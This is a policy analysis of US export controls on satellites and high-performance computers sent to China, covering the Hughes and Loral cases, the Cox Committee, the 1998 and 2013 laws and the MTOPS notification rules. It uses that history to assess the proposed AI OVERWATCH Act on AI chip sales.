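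In February 1996 another Long March rocket exploded, destroying a satellite built by Loral for the operator Intelsat. Insurers wanted someone outside China to confirm the cause, so a Loral vice president chaired a review committee with engineers from several companies, including Hughes. It met in California and then in Beijing, where 22 Chinese engineers and officials attended. The Chinese had traced the failure to a bad solder joint in the guidance system, and the committee agreed. The committee gave China its report before anyone consulted the State Department. Loral informed the U.S. government afterward and maintained that it had passed on no significant technology.

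The House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC* reports that a government team that studied the case was most concerned that China had been exposed to Western methods of diagnosing failures, which could make all of its rockets and missiles more reliable. The solder joint itself was not much of a secret. China then reported 28 successful launches in a row. That is consistent with the team's concern, but China had its own reasons to improve quality after three expensive failures, and we can't tell from the launches alone how much the Americans contributed.

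Hughes's case was a fair argument for taking satellites away from Commerce, since one Commerce official had approved something that State and Defense would probably have stopped. Loral's case was a poor argument for it because its engineers had not asked anyone for approval, and the State Department later penalized Loral under State's own rules. The Loral crash also came about nine months before the 1996 move to Commerce took effect, by the Congressional Research Service's dates, although *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) puts it shortly after the move.

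### The Cox Committee

The *New York Times* reported in April 1998 that the Justice Department was investigating both companies. It also emerged that Clinton had signed a waiver for another Loral satellite, Chinasat-8, that February, although Justice had warned that this could damage a prosecution. Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996. A Justice Department task force reportedly found no evidence that he had corruptly influenced the decision, but the finding became public only in 2000.

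On 18 June 1998 the House voted 409 to 10 to create a select committee on technology transfers to China. Christopher Cox, a California Republican, chaired it, and Norm Dicks of Washington was the senior Democrat. The committee had five Republicans, four Democrats and a budget of $2.5 million, according to *Transfer of Missile and Satellite Technology to China* (Stathis, 1998).

The resolution gave Cox more power than most chairmen have. After consulting Dicks, he could issue subpoenas and order sworn depositions, including abroad. The committee could demand White House papers and intelligence "however classified," and inspect the tax returns of people and companies it named as possible participants.

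It could not simply publish what it found. If the committee voted to release a secret that the administration wanted to keep, the decision went through several more steps:

1. The select committee sent the material to the House Intelligence Committee, which held its own vote.
2. If that committee also favored release, the president had five days to object, personally and in writing.
3. If he objected, the Intelligence Committee could ask the full House to decide in a closed session.

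House Foreign Affairs needed only a committee determination to release the licensing records in November 2026. A future inquiry into AI chips that relied on intelligence about Chinese buyers would face a procedure closer to the one used in 1998.

The House Select Committee's inquiry was well staffed. In six months, its staff questioned more than 150 people and reviewed over 500,000 pages, according to the appendices to the committee's report. The committee used subpoenas to compel questioning 21 times and granted immunity to obtain testimony four times.

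The committee also met resistance. The CIA looked up the names of Hughes employees for the committee, then told Hughes what the committee would probably ask them. Justice Department officials objected that interviews might harm their criminal case. The Pentagon refused to let its licensing staff discuss their managers without an observer present. Loral's lawyers and several employees cited attorney-client privilege and declined to answer some questions. The committee was due to expire within months, and a contempt fight could have outlasted it.

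#### What it concluded about satellites

The committee unanimously approved its classified report on 30 December 1998. Cox and the White House then argued for months about how much to declassify. In March Cox suggested that the House might vote to release an edited version on its own, which Dicks called a "dangerous precedent." The House extended the committee's term instead, and the public version came out on 25 May 1999.

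By then the inquiry had expanded to computer exports and stolen nuclear weapons secrets, which received most of the attention. On satellites, the committee concluded that Hughes and Loral had given China missile design information and know-how without the licenses they needed. It said the help had made Chinese rockets more reliable and would be useful for future missiles, and that in the 1996 case the companies had "deliberately" acted without a license.

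The committee also dismissed two of the more alarming claims. It concluded that Motorola had not shown China how to design a device for releasing two satellites from one rocket, which some feared could be adapted to carry several warheads. It also concluded that the secret encryption boards on Loral's lost satellite had most likely been destroyed in the explosion.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's own findings, published on 7 May, were more restrained. The committee had found no evidence of American technology in China's deployed missiles, and thought help from other foreign countries was probably more important. It still concluded that information from the launches allowed China to improve its present and future missiles. The White House accepted that unauthorized help might assist future missiles but wanted to continue the launches. The two sides therefore disagreed more about whether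 better controls could make the trade safe enough than about what had happened.

### Congress didn't wait for the report

Congress moved satellite licensing to the State Department before the Cox Committee had finished, so the committee's findings cannot have been the reason. In May 1998, about a month before it created the committee, the House added several China provisions to its defense bill. One, which passed 364 to 54, would have banned satellite exports to China. The Senate's bill contained no such restrictions. In September the negotiators dropped the ban and agreed on the transfer.

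Clinton signed the bill on 17 October, although he said he "strongly opposed" the transfer and his national security adviser had reportedly urged a veto. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department* describes this as the second time Congress had used the annual defense bill to roll back looser export rules.

The satellite provisions are in sections 1511 to 1516 of *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999*:

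| Section | What it did |
|---|---|
| 1511 | Stated "the sense of Congress" that business interests must not come before national security, and that presidents should not issue blanket waivers for Chinese launches |
| 1512 | Required the president to certify any export of missile equipment or technology to China at least 15 days in advance |
| 1513 | Moved all satellites and related items from Commerce's list to State's Munitions List on 15 March 1999, except for licenses already issued or applied for |
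| 1514 | Required technology plans approved by the Pentagon, Pentagon monitors paid for by the exporter, State Department licenses for failure reviews, intelligence checks on buyers, and notice to Congress when a license was issued |
| 1515 | Required a 13-part justification with every waiver for a satellite launched by China |
| 1516 | Defined "related items," such as satellite fuel, test equipment and replacement parts |

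Section 1514 did not apply to launches in NATO countries or by other major allies, but section 1513 had no such exception. An American company now needed a State Department license to sell a satellite part to a French company.

Under section 1512, the president has to certify that the export will not harm the American launch industry and that it "will not measurably improve" China's missile or launch capabilities. The second test is strictly worded, but the president applies it himself and Congress gets no special vote. Clinton made such a certification in May 1999 for fuel and equipment used with the Iridium satellites. The first test protects American rocket companies from competition, which has little to do with missiles. Nine of the 13 topics in section 1515 also concern jobs, markets and trade.

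Moving satellites to the Munitions List also gave Congress a 30-day review of large satellite sales to China, because large sales of anything on that list go through Congress's existing notice and waiting period for arms sales. A separate funding law required Commerce to notify Congress before spending money to process satellite licenses for China. Commerce had reported five such applications by February 1999, so members learned about them before a decision. Congress later placed a similar requirement on State.

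#### The fight over carrying it out

The White House tried to soften the transfer. Clinton promised to carry it out "in a manner consistent with current dual-use export license processing," and his staff reportedly drafted an executive order that would have kept a role for Commerce, perhaps a right to appeal State's decisions. The chairmen of six congressional committees wrote to him on 9 December, warning against "direct contravention" of the law.

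The chairmen's letter seems to have worked. In its January plan to Congress, the State Department let Commerce comment but not veto, gave Defense a veto that Commerce could not appeal, and said that no executive order was needed. The State Department (1999) published its rule on 22 March, a week after the transfer took effect. The letter succeeded where many letters about AI chips have failed, probably because the chairmen asked the president to follow a statute rather than change his mind.

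### Penalties and a critique from Stanford

The government never brought criminal charges against the companies. All of them settled with the State Department:

- Lockheed Martin agreed to $13 million in June 2000, over its assessment of a Chinese rocket motor in 1994.
- Loral agreed to $20 million in January 2002, of which $14 million was a fine and the rest was for improving its compliance.
- Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to $32 million in March 2003, after the department charged them with 123 violations.

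These settlements came six to eight years after the conduct, and they were small for companies of this size. The Chinasat-8 contract was worth $200 million, ten times Loral's settlement. Hughes and Boeing did acknowledge that helping a launch operator could contribute to missile development, which Hughes had long disputed.

In December 1999 scholars at Stanford University published a critique of the Cox Committee's report (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). One of its four essays, by Lewis Franklin, covered missile and space technology. The others covered Chinese politics, nuclear weapons secrets and exchanges between weapons laboratories. The scholars objected to the report's inflammatory language and thought it got important facts wrong and drew some unwarranted conclusions. Nicholas Rostow, the committee's former deputy staff director, replied that he had found 50 factual errors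 in the essays.

Little of this affects the case for the transfer. The fiercest argument was over nuclear espionage, where the committee had relied on secret evidence that outsiders could not check. The main facts about the failure reviews came from company records, Pentagon and State Department studies, and Loral's own disclosure. Whether those reviews made Chinese missiles more dangerous was a matter of judgment, and the Senate's cautious assessment has held up better than the sweeping one.

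### Did the transfer stop satellites going to China?

China's commercial launches fell from four in 1998 to one in 1999 and none from 2000 to 2002. Several other things were happening at the time, so the decline can't simply be attributed to the transfer.

The clearest refusal came on 23 February 1999, before the transfer took effect, when the Clinton administration turned down a $450 million Hughes satellite project for a group of investors with ties to the Chinese military. State and Defense had objected and Commerce had supported it, so the existing process could already produce a refusal when the other departments insisted. Clinton issued no more waivers after the one for Chinasat-8, and George W. Bush had issued none by 2003. From September 2001, sanctions over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan blocked satellite exports anyway.

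The State Department's control of licensing affected Chinasat-8. Loral had planned to launch the satellite in May 1999, but State did not approve the technical agreement Loral needed and returned the application without action in January 2001. Senators also used their new position in July 2001, when Jesse Helms and three Republican colleagues urged President Bush not to send Congress any satellite licenses for China. There is no sign that Congress ever had to vote on one.

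### What it cost the industry

#### Licensing times

Satellite companies expected long delays because State had fewer staff and no deadlines. Some predicted that decisions would take two or three times as long as Commerce's 90-day limit. John Holum, a senior State Department official, responded at a June 2000 hearing that satellite cases sent to other agencies had averaged 70 working days in the first six months and 50 in the next eight. Cases that State decided alone took 17 or 18 working days (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Oversight of Satellite Export Controls*, 2001).

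GAO found in 2001 that license applications reviewed by other agencies, as those for a sensitive satellite would be, took an average of 91 calendar days at State and 54 at Commerce. People who wanted to keep satellites at State cited the averages for all licenses, which were 46 days at State and 50 at Commerce. That comparison is misleading because State decided two-thirds of its cases quickly, without consulting other agencies.

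State's average processing time for all licenses also rose, from 32 days in fiscal 1997 to 48 in fiscal 1999. Officials blamed this partly on the satellite transfer, and also on the loss of experienced staff and a growing number of complicated applications. In fiscal 2000, State had 23 licensing officers for 46,000 applications, or about 2,000 each, while Commerce had 51 for 11,000. Congress funded more staff at State only after moving the work there.

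Averages also leave out the exports that had not needed a license before. Holum acknowledged that suppliers of satellite parts now needed permission for activities such as plant visits and bids that included technical data. He thought this might have reinforced a European habit of buying from other Europeans. Congress told State to create a faster licensing process for allies, and by July 2000 State had done so, with four-year licenses that covered many shipments.

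#### Market share

The satellite industry's main evidence was its shrinking share of the world market. Its trade association told members of Congress that American companies had won 76 percent of orders for large communications satellites in 1997 but only 45 percent in 2000. American orders fell from 19 to 13 while the world total grew from 25 to about 29, so a general slump cannot explain the decline. But with so few orders, a handful of contracts can change the percentages a lot, and some of the decline may have come before licensing moved in March 1999.

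Revenue figures cover a longer period. According to Hoffner, American manufacturers had 63 percent of world revenue from 1996 to 1998 and 41 percent from 2002 to 2005. He doubts that the law was to blame, for several reasons:

- The telecommunications bust of 2000 and 2001 hit American companies hard, and Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt.
- Europe and China were building up their space industries anyway.
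- The industry counts a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually three or more years after the order. The good years before 1999 therefore included many satellites that customers had ordered while State was still in charge.
- The American share was recovering by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, with satellites still under State's control.

Hoffner's last point is his best, because the big manufacturers should not have reached a record share while State's licensing was still in force if it had done them permanent damage. His point about delayed revenue helps his case less than it seems to, because satellites launched from 2002 to 2005 would mostly have been ordered from about 1999 to 2002, the first years after the transfer, when companies and officials were struggling with the new rules. So the law may well have caused some of the temporary fall.

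In a 2007 government survey, companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 because of State's licensing. This was about 1 percent of American space revenue but 17 percent of foreign sales. In a later survey, companies reported losses of $988 million to $2 billion from export controls between 2009 and 2012. These estimates came from companies that wanted looser rules, and a company can rarely be sure why it lost a contract.

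#### "ITAR-free" satellites

The State Department's rules are called the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, or ITAR. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began advertising satellites without American parts as "ITAR-free." A buyer could launch one on a Chinese rocket without U.S. government approval, and the first such launch took place in April 2005. American officials cited these satellites for years as proof that the law had backfired.

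The satellites marketed as free of controlled American parts were a weaker example of the move's effects than people supposed. Hoffner reports that the manufacturer had abandoned the line by 2013. State Department investigators also found that its most profitable model had contained such parts all along, because suppliers such as Aeroflex in New York had failed to get licenses.

But foreign buyers may have kept avoiding American parts even though one product line failed. In the 2014 government survey, 257 companies said export rules had encouraged foreign customers to design out American products or avoid buying them. Small suppliers could lose business this way while Boeing and Loral recovered, and figures for whole satellites would not show it. CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch*, a more recent account of space export rules, reports that foreign companies still use "ITAR-free" as a selling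 point.

### The 2013 act

Undoing the transfer took more than a decade. The 1998 act had removed the president's power to change how satellites were controlled (Cowing 2013, *Space Commerce*), so no administration could reverse it by regulation. Howard Berman, a California Democrat, tried to return satellites to Commerce in 2001. The House International Relations Committee approved his proposal, which made an exception for Chinese launches, but the House Armed Services Committee removed it from the bill, and the bill never reached the floor.

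In 2009 Congress asked the Defense and State Departments to assess the risks of loosening the controls. The departments concluded that some satellites and parts contained no technology unique to the United States and were not critical to its security. *Satellite Controls* (Liang, 2012) reports that the defense act for fiscal 2013 then restored the president's authority to move satellites to the Commerce Department's list. SpaceNews reported that he first had to determine that each change was in the interest of national security and notify Congress. Most commercial satellites moved in November 2014.

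Congress banned satellite exports to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. The president can waive the ban only case by case, after finding that a waiver is in the national interest and notifying Congress. Commerce put the satellites in a new category to which the arms embargo on China still applied. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce official who ran the reform, later explained that the embargo was a condition of the reform and covered even insignificant American content in foreign satellites. Hoffner thinks excluding China made the reform possible, because members of Congress could vote for looser controls without seeming to help Beijing.

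### How far satellites resemble AI chips

In CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, James Lewis cites satellite controls as a warning about chip controls. He says Europe subsidized its own component makers to replace American ones, small American suppliers left the business, and China went on to develop one of the world's most successful rockets. The United States also lost a chance to inspect Chinese rockets, as dozens of American experts had been able to do through launches in China. Lewis expects chip controls to strengthen China's chip industry too.

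Lewis's argument about Europe doesn't apply well to AI chips. European companies already built good satellites in 1999, so customers could buy from them instead. A Chinese company that cannot buy an H200 has no French or Japanese equivalent. Its alternative is Huawei, which has struggled to make enough chips. Lewis's argument about China's own efforts is stronger, though Beijing seems determined to build a chip industry whether or not Americans sell.

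Hwang and Weinstein compared satellites with AI in CSET's *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*. They found that export controls slowed a rival's progress but did not prevent it, and lost their effect as the technology became common. Controls worked best when a few countries held the supply chain. AI chips therefore suit controls better than satellites did, because five companies in three countries supply most of the world's chipmaking machines. Hwang and Weinstein still thought controls could have only a limited effect on AI.

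In the 1990s the damage came from engineers' advice, which the satellite licenses did not cover. Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek train its models efficiently, and a license based on the number of chips would not necessarily cover that kind of help either.

The monitoring used for satellite launches would not work for AI chips. The Pentagon could guard a satellite until liftoff, and once in orbit it was out of reach. H200 chips stay in Chinese data centers for years, in quantities too large for any team of monitors to track.

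Moving chip licensing to State would also be a much bigger step than moving satellite licensing was. State had already licensed satellites for most of two decades, but it has never licensed commercial AI chips. It would have to handle sales to the whole world, including to allies, who buy far more of the chips than China does. The Tiananmen sanctions would suspend exports to China of any chip on the Munitions List, but President Trump could waive them in the national interest, as Clinton did for Loral, so the transfer would not guarantee a ban on those sales.

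The 2013 arrangement would suit chips better because Congress let Commerce handle ordinary licensing and wrote the restriction on China into the statute, which spared allies most of the burden. Its weakness is that a president who favored selling chips to China could sign a waiver for each sale.

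## What happened when Congress wrote notification rules for computer exports?

In November 1997 Congress required companies to notify the Commerce Department before selling powerful computers to China and other countries of concern. By September 2000 officials had used these notices to hold up about 200 sales, most of which never received a license. But President Clinton kept raising the performance level at which companies had to give notice, and by March 2001 almost no sales required it. Before each increase Congress received a report and had time to object, but it stopped none of them.

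### Why Congress wanted notice

In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers by how worried officials were about selling computers to them. China was in tier 3, with Russia, India, Israel and 46 others. Officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), an estimate of a machine's top speed that is calculated rather than measured by running real programs.

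Sellers could export computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in tier 3 countries without a license, but needed one for anything above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was connected to the military or to weapons programs. The seller decided which kind of buyer it had. Licenses for computer exports fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997, according to GAO.

Some computers soon reached the wrong buyers. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) recounts that a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers. A Sun Microsystems computer also went from a Hong Kong distributor to a weapons research institute run by China's army. The Sun computer came back to the United States in November 1997, the month the new rules became law as part of the annual defense act. The House created the Cox Committee seven months later.

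### What the act required

The rules are in sections 1211 to 1215 of the defense act for fiscal 1998. Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* has the text as later amended:

- **Section 1211** required notice of any sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, Energy, State or the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected in writing within ten days, the seller needed a license.
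- **Section 1212** ordered a single report on every such computer exported since January 1996, naming the buyers.
- **Section 1213** told Commerce to check on every such computer after it reached a tier 3 country, and to send Congress a yearly list with the results.
- **Section 1214** ordered a GAO study of the security risks.
- **Section 1215** named the committees that would get the reports: Armed Services in both chambers, Senate Banking and what is now House Foreign Affairs.

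The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS level, but he first had to send those committees a report on whether other countries sold comparable computers, all the potential military uses of computers between the old and new levels, and how those uses would affect national security. The new level could take effect only after 180 days. He could also remove countries from tier 3 after 120 days, but the act barred him from removing nuclear-weapon states outside NATO, which included China and Russia.

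### One sale through the system

Suppose a company wanted to sell a 4,000 MTOPS computer to a telephone company in Shanghai in March 1998. The steps below come from *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998), published by the Bureau of Export Administration, which was later renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

1. The company fills in the standard license application form but marks its purpose as "Other." The bureau registers the notice on 2 March, once the form is complete.
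2. Within 24 hours the bureau sends it to the other four agencies.
3. They have nine days to object. Unlike with a license application, officials cannot stop the clock.
4. If nobody objects, the company can ship on 13 March. If even one agency objects, the notice becomes a license application.
5. Within 30 days of shipping, the company reports the buyer's address and the model or serial numbers, so that Commerce can go and look.

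The bureau estimated that the form took 52.5 minutes to complete, and exporters then waited less than two weeks. The process let the government see sales that companies had been approving themselves.

### What the notices caught

GAO reported in September 1999 that the agencies had handled 938 notices by 19 March of that year and objected to 101 of them. China accounted for 503 of the notices and 59 of the objections. Commerce approved 16 of the 101 resulting applications, denied 6 and returned 79 without action. Returning an application in effect blocked the sale, but officials had not necessarily stopped all 79 sales, because some buyers had canceled their orders and some sellers had switched to computers below 2,000 MTOPS.

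The arms control agency raised the most objections, 59, followed by the Defense Department with 55. Many of the arms control agency's objections were to Chinese telecommunications companies, which it thought had close ties to the military. Nine of the 101 objections concerned buyers that had already received similar computers without a license. Commerce replied that these were only 2.61 percent of the earlier unlicensed exports. GAO thought these nine objections showed that the process was working. That seems right, because sellers had apparently misjudged those buyers or known too little about them.

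GAO testified in 2001 that by the end of September 2000, sellers had filed 3,764 notices, agencies had objected to 204 of them, and 165 of the resulting applications had ended without a license. The agencies objected to about 11 percent of notices in the first 13 months but less than 4 percent after that. One possible reason is that the State Department absorbed the arms control agency at the end of March 1999. Sellers may also have learned which buyers to avoid, or more of the notices may have concerned fairly ordinary machines.

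### Checking every computer

Commerce did much worse at checking computers after they had shipped. In the first year, companies exported 390 computers that Commerce had to check. It finished checking 104 of them, or 27 percent, including only one of the 191 in China.

Most of the checks were missing because of a lack of access. China did not allow any checks until June 1998, and then refused them for computers that had arrived earlier. Checks under the new arrangement also depended on an end-user certificate from the Chinese government, which Commerce did not require for all these exports until February 1999. These two problems accounted for 187 of the 190 missing checks in China.

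Commerce also complained that the checks took agents away from investigations and would soon be impossible as computers got faster and cheaper. When GAO asked, the department could not name another check it had skipped for lack of staff or show when the work would become impossible. Its concern about the trend was reasonable, though. By January 2002 the backlog was about 700, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, although some of those computers were no longer advanced enough for the government to control.

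All 104 completed checks were favorable. An unfinished check found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user, so the visits could reveal problems when officials were able to make them.

### From 2,000 to 190,000 MTOPS

Presidents raised the notice level five times in four years. They also set a separate, higher level above which even civilian buyers needed a license, and could raise it immediately.

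| Announced | License level for civilian buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) | Notice level (MTOPS) | Notice level took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 7,000 | 2,000 | February 1998 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | March 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | March 2002 |

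Notices were useful only for computers between the notice level and the license level, since anything above the license level got a full review anyway. GAO called the lower level a "tripwire." On 20 March 2001 both levels reached 85,000 MTOPS, so no computers fell between them. The president had made the notice requirement useless, although Congress had not repealed it.

#### Why Congress shortened its own wait

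In October 2000 Congress cut the waiting period from 180 days to 60. The most likely reason is that the administration was forecasting only about six months ahead. In its August 2000 report, the administration justified the new level by citing processors that manufacturers expected to sell within six months. By the end of a 180-day wait, those processors would be on the market and newer ones would be coming.

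The shorter wait did not apply to the increase announced that August, which took effect after the full 180 days, according to the Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002). It raised the notice level to 28,000 MTOPS on 26 February 2001. Clinton had already announced another increase under the 60-day rule, and the 28,000 MTOPS level lasted 22 days.

### Did the presidents justify the increases?

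GAO reviewed the reports that presidents sent to Congress and found all of them inadequate. It found that the July 1999 report covered foreign supply and military uses but not the effect on national security. Instead, the administration argued that the country needed a strong computer industry. The administration also said that computers below the new levels were so widely available that they were uncontrollable, but it defined neither term.

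The August 2000 report mentioned 22 military uses for computers below the new level. A study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172, according to GAO. Defense officials said they lacked the resources for their own review, so they relied on that study and used only three of its ten categories. The study stated that the government had provided too little information to judge which countries could put such computers to military use, so nobody had done the analysis Congress most wanted.

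A computer rated at 85,000 MTOPS could run all but four of the 194 military applications in the study. A Chinese buyer would not necessarily have been able to run them, since many also require special software and test data. Even so, the computer's capability justified a careful report, and GAO found the same omissions in that report.

The last increase had the weakest evidence behind it. In December 2001 the Bush administration predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, rated at about 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available in early 2002. It named ten companies as producers, but GAO contacted them and found that only Unisys was making such a server. An industry group had asked for the increase, and Commerce had done no formal study of foreign supply.

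All these increases took effect anyway. The act set requirements for the reports but gave Congress no special vote to reject a bad one.

### The industry's case

Computer companies argued that ordinary processors had made the rules outdated, and they were right about the original level of 2,000 MTOPS. By October 1999, single processors from Motorola and AMD exceeded it. By early 2001, a personal computer with a fast Pentium III was rated at 2,637 MTOPS, and one with the new Pentium 4 at about 4,000. If the level had stayed at 2,000, Commerce would have had to inspect desktop computers in Chinese offices.

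Exporters also warned that foreign rivals would take their sales. This argument was less convincing because American companies and their partners dominated the market, and their main competitors were Japanese companies under similar controls. Tier 3 countries also bought only about 6 percent of America's high performance computer exports from January 1996 to September 1997.

Advances in ordinary processors did not justify every increase, either, because a 32-processor server was not a desktop computer. A computer can also remain militarily useful after its level of performance becomes common. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat an account that engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a 958 MTOPS Cray supercomputer.

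The best argument against the rules was that they relied on a flawed measure. MTOPS depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly it could get data from memory. It also rated one machine at a time, but by 2000 engineers had linked ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the license level. GAO concluded that controls on individual computers could not keep this kind of computing power from China. The controls still had some value, though. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, said such clusters were harder to run than to build, and a Defense Department analysis in 2001 found that they did not match a single powerful computer.

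Officials knew that MTOPS was outdated but kept using it partly because Congress had written it into the act. Clinton recommended repealing the rules in January 2001, but the House rejected repeal by 217 votes to 207 in May 2003. BIS replaced MTOPS in April 2006, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

### Numbers, waiting periods and staff

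The 2,000 MTOPS limit was obsolete within about two years. Congress had expected the limit to need adjusting, but it let the president make the changes and asked only for an explanation. A performance limit for AI chips would also become obsolete. It would fail to account for clustering too, since companies routinely link thousands of AI chips. The January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 caps total shipments, which addresses clustering better than a limit on each chip.

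The restriction on China lasted longer because it was tied to a country rather than a performance threshold. The sanctions Congress imposed in February 1990, after the Tiananmen killings, also targeted the country. They suspended licenses for satellites, weapons and police equipment, and told the president to oppose any loosening of allied controls on exports to China, which covered computers among other goods. They did not ban ordinary computers. The president could waive a suspension, and presidents repeatedly did so for satellites. Under the 1997 act, a computer sale went ahead unless an official objected, while under the Tiananmen sanctions, a satellite sale stayed blocked until the president waived the suspension. A waiver is easy to sign, but it makes the president responsible for a particular sale.

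The waiting periods gave Congress time to act, but it did little. A waiting period is more useful if members can force a vote before it ends, or if it begins only once the report is complete.

Staffing mattered at every stage. Agencies had ten days to object to a sale, so an agency with nobody free to read the notice in effect approved it. Defense could not spare people to study military uses, and Commerce could not visit every computer. More money would not have solved some of this, because Beijing decided whether inspectors could enter. But Congress had ordered several large new tasks without making sure that the agencies could do them.

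Section 1211 is still in force, and in 2017 President Trump delegated its reporting duties to the Commerce Secretary. The section applies only when the government raises the performance level below which computers can go to China without a license. The January 2026 rule kept the license requirement for the H200 and changed how BIS judges applications, so it apparently did not trigger the 60-day wait.

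## What would arms-sale-style review of AI chip licenses change?

The AI OVERWATCH Act would make the Commerce Department explain each sale of advanced AI chips to China to two congressional committees at least 30 days before licensing it. Congress would still rarely, if ever, block a sale, because President Trump could veto a resolution against it or hold the resolution until the 30 days ran out. But officials would have to sign new statements about the buyer, and members would learn about a sale before any chips shipped. Negotiators have agreed to put a version of the act in the annual defense bill, which Congress had not passed by 7 December 2026.

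### Which chips and which buyers

Brian Mast's House bill, H.R. 6875, would add a section to the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). As introduced, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) covers the data center chips that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already controls as advanced AI chips, close equivalents, and any other data center chip that meets one of four tests. Three of the tests use two measures from BIS's own rules:

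- **Total processing performance** is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.
- **Performance density** is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimeters.

The bill covers a chip if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, or at least 2,400 with a performance density of 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of 3.2. It also covers a chip that can move 1,400 gigabytes of data a second to and from memory, 1,100 to other chips, or 1,700 for the two combined.

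The bill needs the fourth test to cover chips like Nvidia's H20. The H20 does about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under 2,400. Its density is about 2.9, just under 3.2. It meets none of the first three tests, but its memory moves about 4,000 gigabytes a second, nearly three times the fourth test's limit. The H200's total processing performance is about 15,800, which easily meets the first test.

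Officials could change these numbers later, but only after a long wait and a majority vote in the Operating Committee, the interagency group that settles licensing disputes. Commerce would need support from other departments. Under the 1997 computer law, the president could raise the level alone after sending Congress a report, and he soon raised it so far that the notices stopped.

The bill applies to buyers in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. It also applies to companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries, such as a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. It would not cover an independent Singapore company that rents chips to Chinese customers. If Megaspeed had no Chinese parent, the bill would not have required notice to Congress before it bought its $4.8 billion of chips.

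Arms sales require notice to Congress only above certain dollar values. The chip bill has no minimum, so BIS would have to notify Congress about even a sale of ten H200s. BIS also could not issue a general license covering many sales.

### What officials would have to certify

The under secretary who runs BIS would send each notice to House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking. It would contain a copy of the license application, including the quantity, the final buyer and the license conditions. The under secretary, "in coordination with" the other departments on the Operating Committee, would also have to certify three things:

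- The license has verifiable and enforceable ways to ensure that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" help the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a listed country, even indirectly.
- The sale will not make the chips harder for Americans to get. This includes certifying that there are enough major components, such as high-bandwidth memory, to meet all American demand.
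- The sale will not harm the American lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power.

Officials would have to attach the analyses behind these statements and an assessment of how the sale affects American leadership in AI. The Director of National Intelligence could add a different assessment.

The first certification would be very hard to make honestly for a large Chinese company. The Pentagon lists Tencent as a Chinese military company, and the bill requires officials to explain how the license deals with any Chinese law that makes companies help the security services. The third certification is nearly as hard, since every chip sent to China slightly narrows the American lead. But officials would presumably read "adversely impact" to mean a noticeable effect.

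Under the chip bill, the administration would certify its own decisions, and the bill assigns nobody to check whether a certification is true. The same weakness existed in 1999, when President Clinton certified, as required, that an export of satellite fuel and equipment would not measurably improve China's missiles.

Still, these statements would shift responsibility. The January 2026 rule has the exporter certify that American customers won't face delays. The bill would require a named official to tell Congress the same thing, and that official would find it harder to blame Nvidia if the statement turned out to be wrong.

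#### A freeze on sales and a fast lane for American companies

Two other clauses would affect H200 sales more abruptly than the review. The bill would terminate every existing license to export covered chips to the listed countries, including those for nearly 880,000 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026. BIS would then have to deny all new applications until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a national security strategy on chips.

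The strategy has to answer some of the questions on which the two sides disagree most. The Director of National Intelligence must determine whether Beijing would slow its own chipmaking if it could buy American chips, and estimate what listed countries could do in AI with only the chips they make themselves. In its 2002 review of chipmaking equipment, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) looked for this kind of analysis and found none. But the bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so the length of the freeze would depend on the administration. An administration that wanted to resume sales could submit a thin strategy within weeks.

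The bill would also loosen some controls. A "trusted" American company could send covered chips to any unlisted country without the usual license, as long as it kept ownership and control of them. To qualify, it would have to:

- meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and remote access;
- keep most of its computing power from covered chips in the United States;
- have no more than 10 percent of its ownership in the hands of entities based in listed countries;
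- undergo yearly audits or attest that it complies.

An American cloud company could then ship AI chips to its own data center in Malaysia without waiting for BIS approval. The exemption would not cover Malaysian or French companies, because the bill only directs officials to "consider options" for extending it to allies.

### How the bill changed

Mast's committee replaced the introduced text before approving the bill in January. Roll Call reported that the new version requires a license for chips above one threshold and bars BIS from licensing chips above a second, higher threshold for listed countries. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said the higher "restricted" tier would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China for at least two years. Congress could still block other sales by joint resolution. Two Republicans, Andy Barr and Rich McCormick, voted against the bill and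 did not explain why at the meeting.

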